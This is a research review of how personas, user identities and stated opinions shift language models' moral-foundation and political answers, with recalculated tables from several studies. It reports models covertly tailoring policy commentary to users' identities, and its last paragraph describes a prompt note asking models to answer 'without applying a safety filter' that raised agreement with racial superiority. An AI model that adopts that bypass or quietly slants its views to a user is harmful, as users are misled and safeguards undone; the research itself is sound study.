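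This is rough arithmetic on published averages, and a calculation from the ratings of individual items should replace it. Costa and colleagues have released every persona's rating of every item.

The maximum possible spread should be calculated from the average rating across personas, and the score without a persona is only a stand-in for that. The stand-in fails for GPT-4o Mini, which rates care at 5.00 without a persona. That would make the maximum spread zero, yet the model's care ratings vary by 0.50 between personas. With the average persona scores from the earlier version of the paper, which covered a slightly different set of models, the observed spread as a share of the maximum is 0.34 for care, 0.31 for fairness, 0.35 for authority, 0.37 for loyalty and 0.39 for purity. The conclusion is the same, except that fairness now looks a little steadier than the rest.

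Averaging over items is a second weakness. For DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the care score without a persona and its standard error add up to exactly 5.00. Six items give that sum when five are at 5 and one is lower, provided that the standard errors reflect differences between items and not only between repeated runs. On this reading, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave five of the care items a 5 and the sixth about a 1. The low item may be the statement that killing is never right, which also got a mixed response in Lee and colleagues' study. The other five items would then have no room to rise, even though the average of 4.11 suggests that they do.

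Models also differ. In GPT-4.1 Nano, care and purity vary by nearly the same share of their maximum (0.36 and 0.37). In Llama 4 Scout, the share is 0.17 for care and 0.42 for purity. If any model in the benchmark keeps care steadier than the scale explains, it is most likely Llama 4 Scout.

A defender of the stable core can fairly reply that the limit on variation depends on the mean, and the high mean is part of what needs explaining. Care ratings have room to fall by more than 4 points, and the mean stays high only because the models lower them for only a few of the 100 characters. If the models had played many of the characters as indifferent to suffering, the mean might have dropped to 3, and the limit would have risen to about 2.4. The calculation shows that models vary their care ratings about as much as the high mean allows, but not why the mean is high. Real people also tend to rate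 care highly whatever their politics, so a model that gives most characters a high score may simply be portraying them accurately.

### Characters who lower care or fairness

To find out whether care can fall, we can look for characters who lower it. Costa and colleagues' skeptical statistician (persona 86) describes themselves only as "cautious about misinterpreting results from dimensionality reduction techniques", which summarize many variables in a few. The statistician's scores are averages over the 15 models.

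| Foundation | No persona | Statistician | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.11 | 2.91 | 1.20 | 29% |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.51 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Authority | 2.55 | 1.64 | 0.91 | 36% |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 1.63 | 0.90 | 36% |
| Purity | 1.95 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 48% |

Care loses the most points, which rules out the simplest version of the hypothesis, that the care score stays the same under any persona. But purity started lower and had less room to fall. As a share of its starting score, purity loses nearly half and care less than a third. Anyone who adjusts for the ceiling when scores rise should also adjust for the floor when they fall, and care then looks steadier than the binding foundations again.

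The results also fit the idea that a cautious character rates everything lower. The five foundations keep the same order, and their average drops by 0.97 points. Care drops about 0.23 points more than the average does, with a standard error of 0.12 on each of the two care averages. That difference is too small to show that the statistician cares less about suffering in particular.

The results for the Christmas traditionalist are better evidence that the care score is protected, because authority and purity rise for this character, so the models are clearly not rating everything lower. Fairness falls from 4.41 to 3.61, while care goes from 4.11 to 4.20. Both scores had about 4 points of room to fall and only fairness fell, so the ceiling can't explain why care held steady.

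The same result is evidence against treating care and fairness as a pair. One MFQ fairness item states that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing, and a model may well predict that a traditionalist would disagree. The other fairness items are about equal treatment and rights, which few people reject. Fairness scores may therefore change whenever a persona has views on economic equality, as the equality score did in the experiment with survey-based personas.

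Costa and colleagues did not include a character meant to be cruel. The profit-minded developer comes closest. To learn how far care can fall, researchers have to tell a model outright to reject care.

### Telling a model which values to hold

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, did this with ten models and 32 values, including the ten in Schwartz's theory and the moral foundations. In the prompt, they told the model that it was a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a principle, and described the principle in a sentence. The model then answered questions from 500 prompts, for example whether to give a large sum to charity or keep it for a long-planned luxury.

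Scoring such answers is difficult. When Kim and colleagues had several language models rate the same texts directly from -10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it), the ratings had opposite signs for 48 percent of the texts. Asking the models to rank texts against each other reduced this to 29 percent. The researchers therefore built a database of texts and had models compare them in pairs. They gave each text i a strength θ_i and chose the strengths that best explained the comparisons:

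probability that i ranks above j = exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j))

If one text is 1 unit stronger than another, it wins about 73 percent of the comparisons. The researchers then converted the strengths to the scale from -10 to 10. To score a new answer, they had a judge model rank it among five texts from the database three times, then found the strength that best fitted those rankings. They calibrated the scale separately for each value, so 3 points on benevolence and 3 points on conformity aren't the same amount.

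Models differed greatly on benevolence and universalism, the two Schwartz values closest to care. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, stayed near their default scores even when the prompt told them to strongly reject these values. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 dropped substantially on both, while GPT-4.1 and three other models were in between. This split is evidence against harm avoidance being a core value that all models share.

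When the prompt described a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them and offered the choice between the charity and the luxury, Claude 4 Sonnet declined the role because it could normalize harmful attitudes toward loved ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted it and kept the money. A judge looking for benevolence would probably rank Claude's refusal as supportive, since it defends loved ones, so an unchanged score like Claude's can mean that the model refused to play the part. Refusing is arguably a firmer way of keeping to a value, but it is little evidence of how the model would portray such a person if it agreed to.

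Kim and colleagues report that values with a high default score, such as security, mostly moved down, which they attribute to limited room at the top of the scale. On one set of questions, benevolence averaged 6.5 when the prompt asked for it and -3.3 when the prompt told models to reject it, so models went past neutral into opposing it.

Conformity, which is closer to the authority foundation than to care, was among the hardest values to move in either direction, whereas personas move authority easily and barely move care. A direct instruction to reject conformity left its score at 4.7, but an instruction to reject its two components, following rules and not upsetting others, lowered the score to -1.7. A value can look fixed because the instruction was badly worded.

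Kim and colleagues also tried a cue closer to a user identity. They gave the models a few short texts that a user had written or agreed with, such as a call for a wealth tax, and asked them to infer the user's values and answer accordingly. The models kept the same order from least to most changeable, but the largest shifts became smaller.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, asked the same question about a newer set of models. They built dilemmas in which two of Schwartz's values conflict. In one, an athlete is about to break a world record when a rival collapses, and stopping to help means losing the record. Ten models answered each dilemma with no role, as someone on one side (a sportsman who puts compassion above victory) and as someone on the other (an athlete focused on records). GPT-4o rated from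 1 to 6 how much the author of each answer resembled a person guided by the value. Its scores correlated with human raters' scores at 0.75, about as well as the human raters' scores correlated with each other (0.76).

The scores in the table are averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's results for each model. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's overall average, so zero is the model's typical score.

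| Value | No role | Role that favors the value | Role that favors the rival value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 2.07 | 2.29 | -0.59 |
| Universalism | 1.90 | 1.97 | -0.82 |
| Security | 1.85 | 2.30 | 0.72 |
| Conformity | 0.86 | 1.72 | -0.94 |
| Tradition | 0.80 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| Power | -1.69 | 1.34 | -1.86 |

Benevolence and universalism rise by only 0.2 and 0.1 points because they start so high. In four of the ten models, benevolence and security reach exactly the same top score, probably the scale's maximum of 6. But benevolence and universalism each fall by about 2.7 points when the role favors the rival value, compared with 0.8 for tradition. An experiment that only tried to raise these two values would have made them look almost fixed.

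Part of benevolence's fall comes from the study's design. Benevolence conflicts only with power or achievement there, so a model that argues for the record-breaking athlete can hardly avoid arguing against helping. Tradition conflicts with different values, so the sizes of the two falls are hard to compare. Still, when the role called for it, the models argued the other side instead of continuing to defend compassion.

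Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max a blunter instruction, to act as a person governed entirely by a single supreme principle, and ranked the ten values by how strongly the answers expressed them. The named value came first in all 20 cases, even when it was power or hedonism, which had been the bottom two in both models without the instruction. Universalism and benevolence had started in the top three, so it means little that they came first when named. But the results do show that neither keeps its place when the prompt puts another value first. The ranks don't show how far the two fell, and the researchers did not test an instruction to reject them.

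Models resisted more when asked to discuss critics' claims that a value can do harm. On a scale from -2 (strong criticism) to +2 (strong defense), universalism averaged 0.79 and self-direction 0.57, and neither went below zero in any model. Benevolence averaged only 0.24 and went below zero in five of the ten models. If this experiment shows a protected set of values, the set includes independence of thought and concern for all people, but care for people close to oneself is borderline.

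GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study, seems to be cautious about taking on any role fully, and its benevolence score changes about as much as its scores for other values. The gap between its scores in favorable and opposing roles is 1.47 points for benevolence, 1.56 for power and 1.50 for hedonism. Its benevolence score stays at 0.68 even in roles that favor power or achievement, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's falls to -1.98. Its power score also stays low, at -0.42, when its role is to argue for power, compared with 2.42 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

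## Whether models shift as much as real groups differ

Real liberals and conservatives differ about twice as much on purity as on care, so a model that plays both accurately should show the same pattern. A small shift on care is evidence of a fixed value only if it is smaller than the difference between real groups. In the most direct comparison so far, role-played liberals and conservatives gave nearly the same care ratings, while real ones were more than half a point apart. On purity, the role-played groups were further apart than the real ones. Part of this result may come from the model's tendency to agree with everything when playing a conservative.

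### How far apart real people are

Graham and colleagues (2009) gave the MFQ to 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a research website. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) reports the differences for each half of the questionnaire. Conservatives scored lower than liberals on care, by 0.57 points on the relevance items and 0.55 on the agreement items. They scored higher on purity, by 0.69 points on relevance and 1.41 on agreement, so asking about agreement instead of relevance roughly doubles the purity gap.

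The same participants also filled in parts of the questionnaire as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The table averages the two halves of the questionnaire, and a positive number means conservatives score higher. The extremes are people who chose either end of a seven-point political scale.

| Foundation | Real gap | Real gap between extremes | Imagined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
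| Care | -0.56 | -0.80 | -1.16 |
| Fairness | -0.69 | -1.00 | -1.41 |
| Loyalty | +0.30 | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.33 | +1.55 |
| Purity | +1.05 | +1.44 | +1.72 |

People knew the direction of every difference but exaggerated its size. They thought typical liberals and conservatives were further apart than even extreme ones really are. On the items about the relevance of care, they guessed that the typical conservative would score 2.46, but real conservatives averaged 3.43. Liberals exaggerated the most, but conservatives also exaggerated how much their own side values loyalty, authority and purity. Models learn from what people write about their opponents as well as about themselves, so they could have picked up either the real gaps or the exaggerated ones.

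Visitors to a psychology website aren't typical Americans, so Graham and colleagues also used a short version of the MFQ from a telephone survey of 1,001 people, chosen to represent the country. The gaps in that survey were smaller, at 0.40 points for care and 0.73 for purity.

### Four models as liberals and conservatives

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) compared language models role-playing partisans with the 2,212 people from the 2009 paper. The study pooled answers from GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna 30B Uncensored, an open model with few safety restrictions. The models rated moral statements from 0 to 5 without explaining their ratings.

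The models did this under three conditions. In the first, they had no role, and in the second, the prompt told them to answer from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, without emphasizing it. In the third, they played characters from short biographies, 14 for each side, based on traits that Pew surveys associate with liberals or conservatives. One conservative character is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa, and one liberal character is a 27-year-old agnostic who founded a tech startup in Singapore.

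The comparison with people comes down to one ratio:

ratio = (model as conservative − model as liberal) / (real conservatives − real liberals)

A ratio of 1 means the model's answers shift as much as the real groups differ, and a ratio above 1 means the model exaggerates the difference. A ratio near 0 means the answers barely change with the identity, and a negative ratio means they move in the opposite direction from the real difference. The model's baseline doesn't affect the ratio because it cancels out when one role's answers are subtracted from the other's.

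The paper reports how far each role moved the models from their answers without a role. On purity, the conservative role lowered the score by 0.16 points and the liberal role lowered it by 1.67, a gap of 1.50 when calculated from unrounded scores. Dividing this by the real gap of 1.05 gives a ratio of 1.4. On care, the conservative role raised the score by 0.07 points and the liberal role raised it by 0.04, a gap of 0.03. The real gap is -0.56, so the ratio is -0.05.

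The next table does the same for all five foundations. The paper prints the conservative role's purity difference from real conservatives as -0.49, but the other columns only add up if it is +0.49.

| Foundation | Real gap | Model gap, told its politics | Ratio | Model gap, biographies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | -0.56 | +0.03 | 0.0 | -0.28 | 0.5 |
| Fairness | -0.69 | -0.14 | 0.2 | -0.32 | 0.5 |
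| Loyalty | +0.30 | +0.89 | 3.0 | +1.58 | 5.4 |
| Authority | +0.82 | +1.55 | 1.9 | +2.74 | 3.4 |
| Purity | +1.05 | +1.50 | 1.4 | +2.57 | 2.4 |

The loyalty ratios are large mainly because the real gap is so small. Otherwise, as the stable-core hypothesis predicts, the models exaggerate the differences between groups on the binding foundations and understate them on care and fairness.

The models rated care about 4.0 in both political roles, while real liberals average 3.8 and real conservatives 3.2. The ceiling effect can't explain why the models showed no such gap, because they had plenty of room to rate care lower in the conservative role.

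The exact ratios are less certain than the pattern. The human gaps in the paper match the average over both halves of the MFQ, but the researchers describe giving the models only agreement statements. If the models are compared with human gaps from the agreement half alone, the purity ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.1 and the authority ratio from 1.9 to 1.3. Using human gaps from the telephone survey instead raises the purity ratio to 2.1. The models may therefore exaggerate the purity gap a lot or hardly at all. The care ratio stays near zero in every comparison.

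### A conservative who agrees with everything

In the conservative role, the models scored 0.44 to 0.80 points higher than real conservatives on all five foundations, including compassion and fairness as well as authority and purity. In the liberal role, they were on average within 0.05 points of real liberals. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues noticed that models given no role also rated most things higher than people did, but could not tell whether this came from a tendency to agree with statements or from their prompt.

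One way to remove such a habit is to subtract the average gap across all five foundations from each foundation's gap, which gives a relative gap. In the models that were told their politics, the average gap is 0.764, so the relative gap for care is 0.027 − 0.764 = −0.737. In real people, the average gap is 0.183, so the relative gap is −0.560 − 0.183 = −0.743, which is almost identical.

| Foundation | Real people | Model told its politics | Model with biographies | People imagining partisans |
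|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | -0.74 | -0.74 | -1.54 | -1.47 |
| Fairness | -0.87 | -0.91 | -1.58 | -1.72 |
| Loyalty | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.33 | +0.55 |
| Authority | +0.63 | +0.78 | +1.48 | +1.23 |
| Purity | +0.87 | +0.74 | +1.31 | +1.41 |

Measured this way, models told they were liberal or conservative reproduce the priorities of real liberals and conservatives quite well, including on care. Models that played the biographies come closer to the stereotypes people hold of each other, and show about twice the real difference on care.

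Relative gaps don't settle whether models hold care fixed. They always add up to zero, so a model that left care unchanged and only raised authority and purity would also show a relative fall in care. The published figures fit either explanation. Models may give care less weight for conservatives, with a general rise in agreement masking the drop, or they may leave care unchanged and shift the other values. Researchers could test this by adding statements unrelated to morality, since a character who agrees more with everything would rate those higher too.

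Unlike the political labels, the biographies also vary traits other than politics. The conservative characters tend to be older, rural, Protestant and without a degree, while the liberal ones tend to be young, urban and not religious. Real people who differ in all these ways probably have values further apart than the average liberal and conservative. In Greco and colleagues' personas, religion alone moved purity by about 1.5 points. A fair comparison would use real people who match the biographies, which Smith-Vaniz and colleagues didn't have. Even so, the biographies put the two sides 2.74 points apart on authority, about twice the gap between extreme liberals and extreme conservatives.

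Without a role, the four models answered much as they did in the conservative role, differing reliably only on fairness. Abdulhai and colleagues had found something similar in GPT-3, whose default scores were closest to those of real conservatives because it gave the five foundations fairly equal weight. When they told GPT-3 that it was conservative, its fairness score fell and its answers moved further from those of real conservatives. They suggested that it had absorbed a caricature of conservatives. The conservative GPT-3 also gave an average of $24 to a children's charity, compared with $96 for the liberal one, and gave nothing in seven of ten runs. The researchers cite evidence that American conservatives donate more than liberals, the opposite of the model's pattern.

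Later and larger models probably have different default moral judgments from the four models in the AIES study. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models, with no persona, 116 short descriptions of people breaking a moral or social rule. The models judged violations of care and fairness more severely than a national sample of Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. Larger models were further from the human average. Such a model has to change its judgments a lot to play a conservative, whereas the models in the AIES study had to do so to play a liberal.

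### Open-weight models, Americans and Koreans

*Political Bias in LLMs* (Münker, 2025), an earlier study first released in August 2024, used a blunter prompt. Münker told 12 open-weight models that they were "politically and ethically" conservative, moderate or liberal, and also tested each model without a persona. He collected 50 completed questionnaires for every combination and compared them with answers from 1,613 anonymous web participants, 7,226 Americans and 478 South Koreans.

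The paper gives only the overall distance between a model's five scores and a human group's, which isn't enough to calculate separate ratios for care and purity. On average, liberal personas were 0.67 points from real liberals, and conservative personas were 0.97 points from real conservatives. In at least eight of the 12 models, the moderate persona was closer to American conservatives than the conservative persona was. A model that shifts too far would produce this pattern, but so would one that agrees with everything when it plays a conservative.

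A persona can't be much closer to one group than to another unless the groups themselves are far apart. Mistral 7B's liberal persona was 0.29 points from American liberals and 1.51 from American conservatives, so those two groups must differ by at least 1.2 points per foundation on average. The largest gap between a persona's distances to South Korean liberals and conservatives is 0.38, and personas from three different models have exactly that gap. This suggests that Korean liberals and conservatives are only about 0.4 points apart. If so, a model that plays a Korean conservative with an American conservative's profile exaggerates the Korean political divide roughly threefold.

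The 1.2-point gap is also well above the average gap of 0.68 in the Project Implicit sample. It comes from American college students who filled in the questionnaire on a moral psychology website and may have unusually clear political views. In the AIES study, models that were told a person's politics had an average gap of 0.82 points, so they would understate the political divide overall compared with these students. Whether models exaggerate therefore depends on which people they are compared with. The near-zero result for care would still hold with the student sample unless these students happened to agree on care.

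### Exaggeration in newer models

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked whether models exaggerate more than people do when both guess what a party stands for. They used ten political questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, as well as MFQ answers from 919 people. On the political questions, Democrats and Republicans placed themselves on a scale, usually from 1 to 7, and then both people and models placed the two parties on it. The researchers described the exaggeration with one parameter, γ:

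predicted position of a group = its real position + γ × (its real position − the other group's real position)

If γ is 0, the guess is accurate. If the same γ applies to both groups, the predicted gap is 1 + 2γ times the real one, so the purity ratio of 1.4 in the AIES study would correspond to a γ of about 0.2. Models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B often exaggerated the parties' positions more than the human guessers did. Prompts that warned the models about stereotyping reduced this exaggeration but did not remove it.

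Current models still exaggerate the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), models answered opinion surveys as people with given demographic traits, and the partisan gap in their answers was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one. Comparing two separate samples of real people in the same way gave ratios of 0.98 to 1.09, so chance explains very little of the excess. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated the gap the most. It answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made the answers more consistent with each other.

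Models get the variation within groups wrong, as well as the average gap between them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60 to 69 percent among simulated ones. Simulated conservatives disagree with each other much less than real conservatives do. These newer results are about opinions, though, and don't directly measure care.

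In the Project Implicit sample, people in the same political group differed from one another almost as much on care as on purity, with standard deviations of about 0.9 and 1.0. In Costa and colleagues' benchmark, the spread between personas was 0.98 for purity but only 0.63 for care. The models' answers therefore varied about as much as people's on purity, but only about 70 percent as much on care.

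The human figures are averages over several items, so people's answers to single items, which the benchmark uses, would vary even more. But the benchmark's short sketches give a model little reason to make one character less compassionate than another. To test whether models understate how much people differ on care, researchers would have to give models descriptions of real people whose answers to the questionnaire are known.

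## How far policy opinions move

Information about a user's politics can greatly change a model's comments on policy. In Fu and colleagues' experiment with 13 models, the most changeable model's commentaries differed by 15.8 points on a 20-point scale (79 percent) between the users who got its most left-wing commentaries and those who got its most right-wing ones. The least changeable model's commentaries differed by 4.0 points (20 percent). Perez and colleagues had already found in 2022 that language models repeat users' political views back to them. Fu and colleagues also separated two possible triggers, the user's identity and an opinion the user states.

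### One news item under four conditions

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 450 policy dilemmas for the experiment, 15 on each of 30 subjects. The subjects span the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. They include tax, immigration reform, electric vehicles, online speech and foreign aid, but not abortion or gun control. GPT-4.1 then turned each dilemma into a short news item with facts supporting each side.

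One dilemma asks how different industries see the balance between environmental regulation and economic growth. Its news item reports that, after stricter air quality standards, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22 percent while manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12 percent. Every model commented on this item under four conditions:

- **Baseline:** The model sees only the news item.
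- **Identity only:** The system message adds a profile of the user, for example as one of the "Faith and Flag Conservatives", an older, highly religious and mostly Republican group.
- **Opinion only:** The user adds a first-person argument for one side, which gives no hint of who is writing.
- **Identity and opinion:** The model sees the profile and an argument in that person's voice. Here, the user has lived in the county all their life and complains that the 12 percent is a big hit for a small-town business.

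With nine types of user and two directions of argument, this makes 30 commentaries per news item and 13,500 per model. The three language models that scored each commentary from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right) saw the dilemma and the news item, but not the user's profile or argument. The shift is the difference between two averages of their scores:

shift = score with the cue − score for the same news item at baseline

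In the fourth condition, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that stricter rules can hurt small businesses and families, who may feel the rules are an unfair burden. The judges gave this commentary +8.5, in the band for texts that explicitly put right-leaning values first. But the commentary also described the rules as well-intentioned and included a suggestion to consider both the environment and the local economy. Many readers would call that a mild lean to the right, so a shift of 8 or 9 points on this scale may mostly reflect different emphasis rather than a move to the other political side.

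Fu and colleagues rely on differences between conditions because a judge who always scores too far right adds the same error to both scores, and subtraction removes it. But if judges use the ends of the scale too freely, the differences are still exaggerated.

### What a user's identity does on its own

Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, both Chinese, were the two models that moved by up to 9 points toward right-leaning users. They moved by up to 7 points, or 35 percent of the scale, toward left-leaning users. The distance between a model's furthest left and furthest right average shift was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 14.4 for GLM-4.7, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. The other nine models were in between.

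A more extreme identity did not always produce a larger shift. Faith and Flag Conservatives are the furthest right of the nine groups, but six of the 13 models moved 1.2 to 4.0 points less for them (6 to 20 percent of the scale) than for the more moderate Committed Conservatives. Fu and colleagues read some of the commentaries and found that these models had started to analyze the group from the outside instead of writing from its point of view. A stronger cue can therefore make a model stop adopting the identity, which complicates the idea that every value moves if the cue is strong enough.

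Two features of the prompt probably enlarge the identity effect. First, the profile of Faith and Flag Conservatives includes the group's opinions, for example that 75 percent prefer military strength to diplomacy. For a dilemma about military spending, a profile like this comes close to stating the user's view. Second, the system message tells the model that it is writing an analysis for this user, asks for an opinion and forbids any mention of the user's background. These instructions encourage the model to tailor its commentary and prevent it from disclosing that it has done so. But Fu and colleagues expect larger shifts in long conversations, where a model's position can change gradually, so their figures could overstate or understate the effect in everyday use.

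Fu and colleagues report stance shifts only for the five policy areas combined. For each area, they report how often a commentary ignored trade-offs and treated one position as the only defensible one, a flaw that correlated with the size of the stance shift. The table shows averages over the 13 models, calculated from the paper's figures for each model.

| Policy area | One-sided at baseline | One-sided with user identity | Rise in points |
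|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 8% | 26% | 18 |
| Welfare | about 25% | about 38% | 13 |
| Energy | 18% | 30% | 12 |
| Technology | 12% | 22% | 10 |
| Diplomacy | 26% | 33% | 8 |

Identity had the largest effect on economic questions, where models were the most balanced without it. That balance left more room for one-sidedness to rise, but the five areas rank in the same order when each rise is divided by the largest rise possible. Models again differed widely, with the share of one-sided commentaries on the economy rising from 16 to 63 percent in Gemma 4 31B and falling from 13 to 11 percent in Llama 3.3 70B.

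### When the user states an opinion

Some models moved more in response to a user's stated opinion than to the user's identity, and these were mostly not the models that moved in response to identity. The table compares three models. The identity column gives the distance between a model's furthest left and furthest right shifts, and the opinion column gives the distance between its shifts after a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument. A negative number means the model moved away from the user's opinion.

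| Model | Identity only | Share of scale | Opinion only | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | 79% | -5.2 | -26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 23% | 10.3 | 52% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 20% | 8.3 | 42% |

GLM-4.7 also followed identities closely and opinions very little, and Qwen3-32B moved only 1.1 points (5.5 percent of the scale) between opposite opinions. The models' rankings on the two measures correlated at -0.76, so those that followed identities more tended to follow opinions less. The exact correlation is uncertain with only 13 models, but Kimi K2.5 would clearly have looked resistant to its users in a test that used only stated opinions.

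The position of the opinion in the prompt may explain some of its effect. *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026) found that models favor whichever answer comes last, and that they agree with users more when the user's opinion comes last. Fu and colleagues put the opinion at the end of the prompt, after the news item. When they moved it into the system message, ahead of the news item, in a small check on 30 items, Llama 3.3 70B still shifted by a statistically significant amount. An identity moved into the user's message also kept its effect on Qwen3-32B, so placement alone doesn't explain the shifts.

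Opinions also make the commentaries more visibly one-sided than identities do. Over all policy areas, the share of one-sided commentaries rose from 18 percent at baseline to 38 percent when the model was told the user's opinion and 30 percent when it was told the user's identity. The share that left out one side's facts rose from 9 percent to 28 and 20 percent, respectively. A commentary that has shifted because of the user's identity is therefore more likely to look balanced than one that has shifted because of an opinion, and a user who has stated no opinion has little reason to suspect the shift.

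### Identity and opinion together

An identity and an opinion together moved the models by less than the sum of their separate effects. The combined shift had an average size of 3.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the model, or 19 to 36 percent of the scale. The two separate shifts add up to 6.6 to 10.5 points, or 33 to 53 percent. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

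The average includes cases where a conservative user argues for a left-leaning policy, so the two cues pull in opposite directions. But even when identity and opinion agreed, the combined shift was 5.4 to 6.4 points, less than the sum of the separate shifts. Part of this gap arises because the scale ends at 10. If a commentary starts at 0 and moves 9 points for the user's identity, an opinion can add only 1 more. This limit matters for Kimi K2.5, but it should matter little for a model whose separate shifts add up to only 6.6 points.

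Some models' answers seemed to depend more on the user's stated identity than on the opinion the user argued for. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B still moved to the right by 6.9 and 6.8 points, about a third of the scale. If this holds up, a user who disagrees with their own group would still get the group's opinion.

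However, the arguments don't always lean in the direction that the experiment assumes. GPT-4.1 had to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning argument for every type of user. One published example, meant to be right-leaning, is about parental leave and is written as a member of the Outsider Left, a group of young and very liberal voters. The user describes a cousin whose boss let her take extra weeks off, complains that such leave depends on luck, and asks whether it is time to make paid leave a right. That is a left-leaning argument, so a model that moved left after reading it would only be agreeing with the text. If the arguments written for conservative users had the same flaw, the rightward shifts of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B would be weaker evidence that identity overrides opinion.

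Human checks covered only a small part of the material. In 93.5 percent of cases, crowd workers confirmed which of the two answers to a dilemma was left-leaning. Two members of the researchers' lab rated 30 of the 450 news items and found 95 percent of them balanced. They also rated 30 of the arguments written for particular types of user and found that 78 percent clearly reflected the intended type.

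The judging is also a weak point because GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 31B were both judges and test subjects, so they scored their own commentaries. The three judges ranked baseline commentaries very similarly, with correlations of at least 0.91. They agreed less on the shifts, with correlations of at least 0.62 for identity alone and between 0.38 and 0.76 for identity and opinion together, so the direction of the shifts is much more certain than their size.

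The scale fits only American politics. A commentary that takes no side scores near zero, but so may one that combines a left-leaning view on wages with a right-leaning view on trade. The nine voter types date from 2021, and Fu and colleagues note that American voters have realigned since then. They also did not compare the shifts with the opinions of real members of the nine groups, so it is unclear whether a 9-point shift exaggerates the difference between voters, as models do on authority and purity when they role-play partisans.

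### Personas that set the starting point

When Fu and colleagues had five of the models play a left-wing, centrist or right-wing voter, the persona mostly set the model's starting position. It explained between 11 percent (o4-mini and Mistral Small 3.2) and 25 percent (DeepSeek V3.1) of the variation in stance scores, while the user's identity explained between 4 and 15 percent. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, the two models that follow users' identities the most, were not among the five, so a persona might still make their stances steadier.

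The best evidence on how many points a persona moves a model's political scores comes from *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). The study gave eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families the Political Compass Test, which asks respondents to agree or disagree with 62 statements on a four-point scale. The test produces an economic score from left to right and a social score from libertarian to authoritarian, both between -10 and +10. Each model answered with no persona, as a centrist, and as a member of each of the four combinations of economic and social position, such as libertarian left.

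A model that ignores the statements and always picks the first option still scores +4.36 on this test's social scale, well into the authoritarian range. The researchers therefore repeated the test with 300 prompt variations per condition, including reversed answer orders, different wordings and 14 languages. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, or up to 4 percent of the scale.

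Personas moved the larger models much further. Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of -2.73 without a persona, -7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire economics. The two persona scores are 14.4 points apart, 72 percent of the scale. The move to the right was larger than the move to the left (48 percent of the scale versus 23 percent), mainly because the model started on the left. Gemma 3 1B stayed near the center whatever persona it was given. Its answers leaned toward the persona's politics only half the time, as random answers would, so its steady score reflects a failure to play the role.

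The researchers also counted how often a model's most likely answer to a statement pointed toward the persona's politics. The table gives averages over the seven models other than Gemma 3 1B, calculated from the paper's figures. Chance is 0.50.

| Persona | Economic answers | Social answers |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 |
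| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |

When models played the authoritarian left, they moved their economic answers to the left but did not move their social answers toward authoritarianism. The same models gave authoritarian answers fairly often as the authoritarian right, so the problem seems to be the combination of left-wing economics and authoritarian social views. In one free-text answer, Gemma 3 27B played the authoritarian left and rejected a claim of racial superiority because it conflicts with socialist equality, even though the test counts agreeing with that claim as authoritarian. Explicit refusals made up only 0.04 percent of all the models' explanations for this persona's social answers. Debevc and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the training data, in safety training or in how the test classifies its statements.

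A model can also change such answers without any persona. Some of the prompts included one of five short notes about the task, one of which told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a chat version of the test, this note raised agreement with the statement on racial superiority in all 12 model variants, by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). The researchers describe this result as exploratory, but it matters for the stable-core hypothesis because a model that holds an answer steady under identity cues may still change it after a plain instruction.

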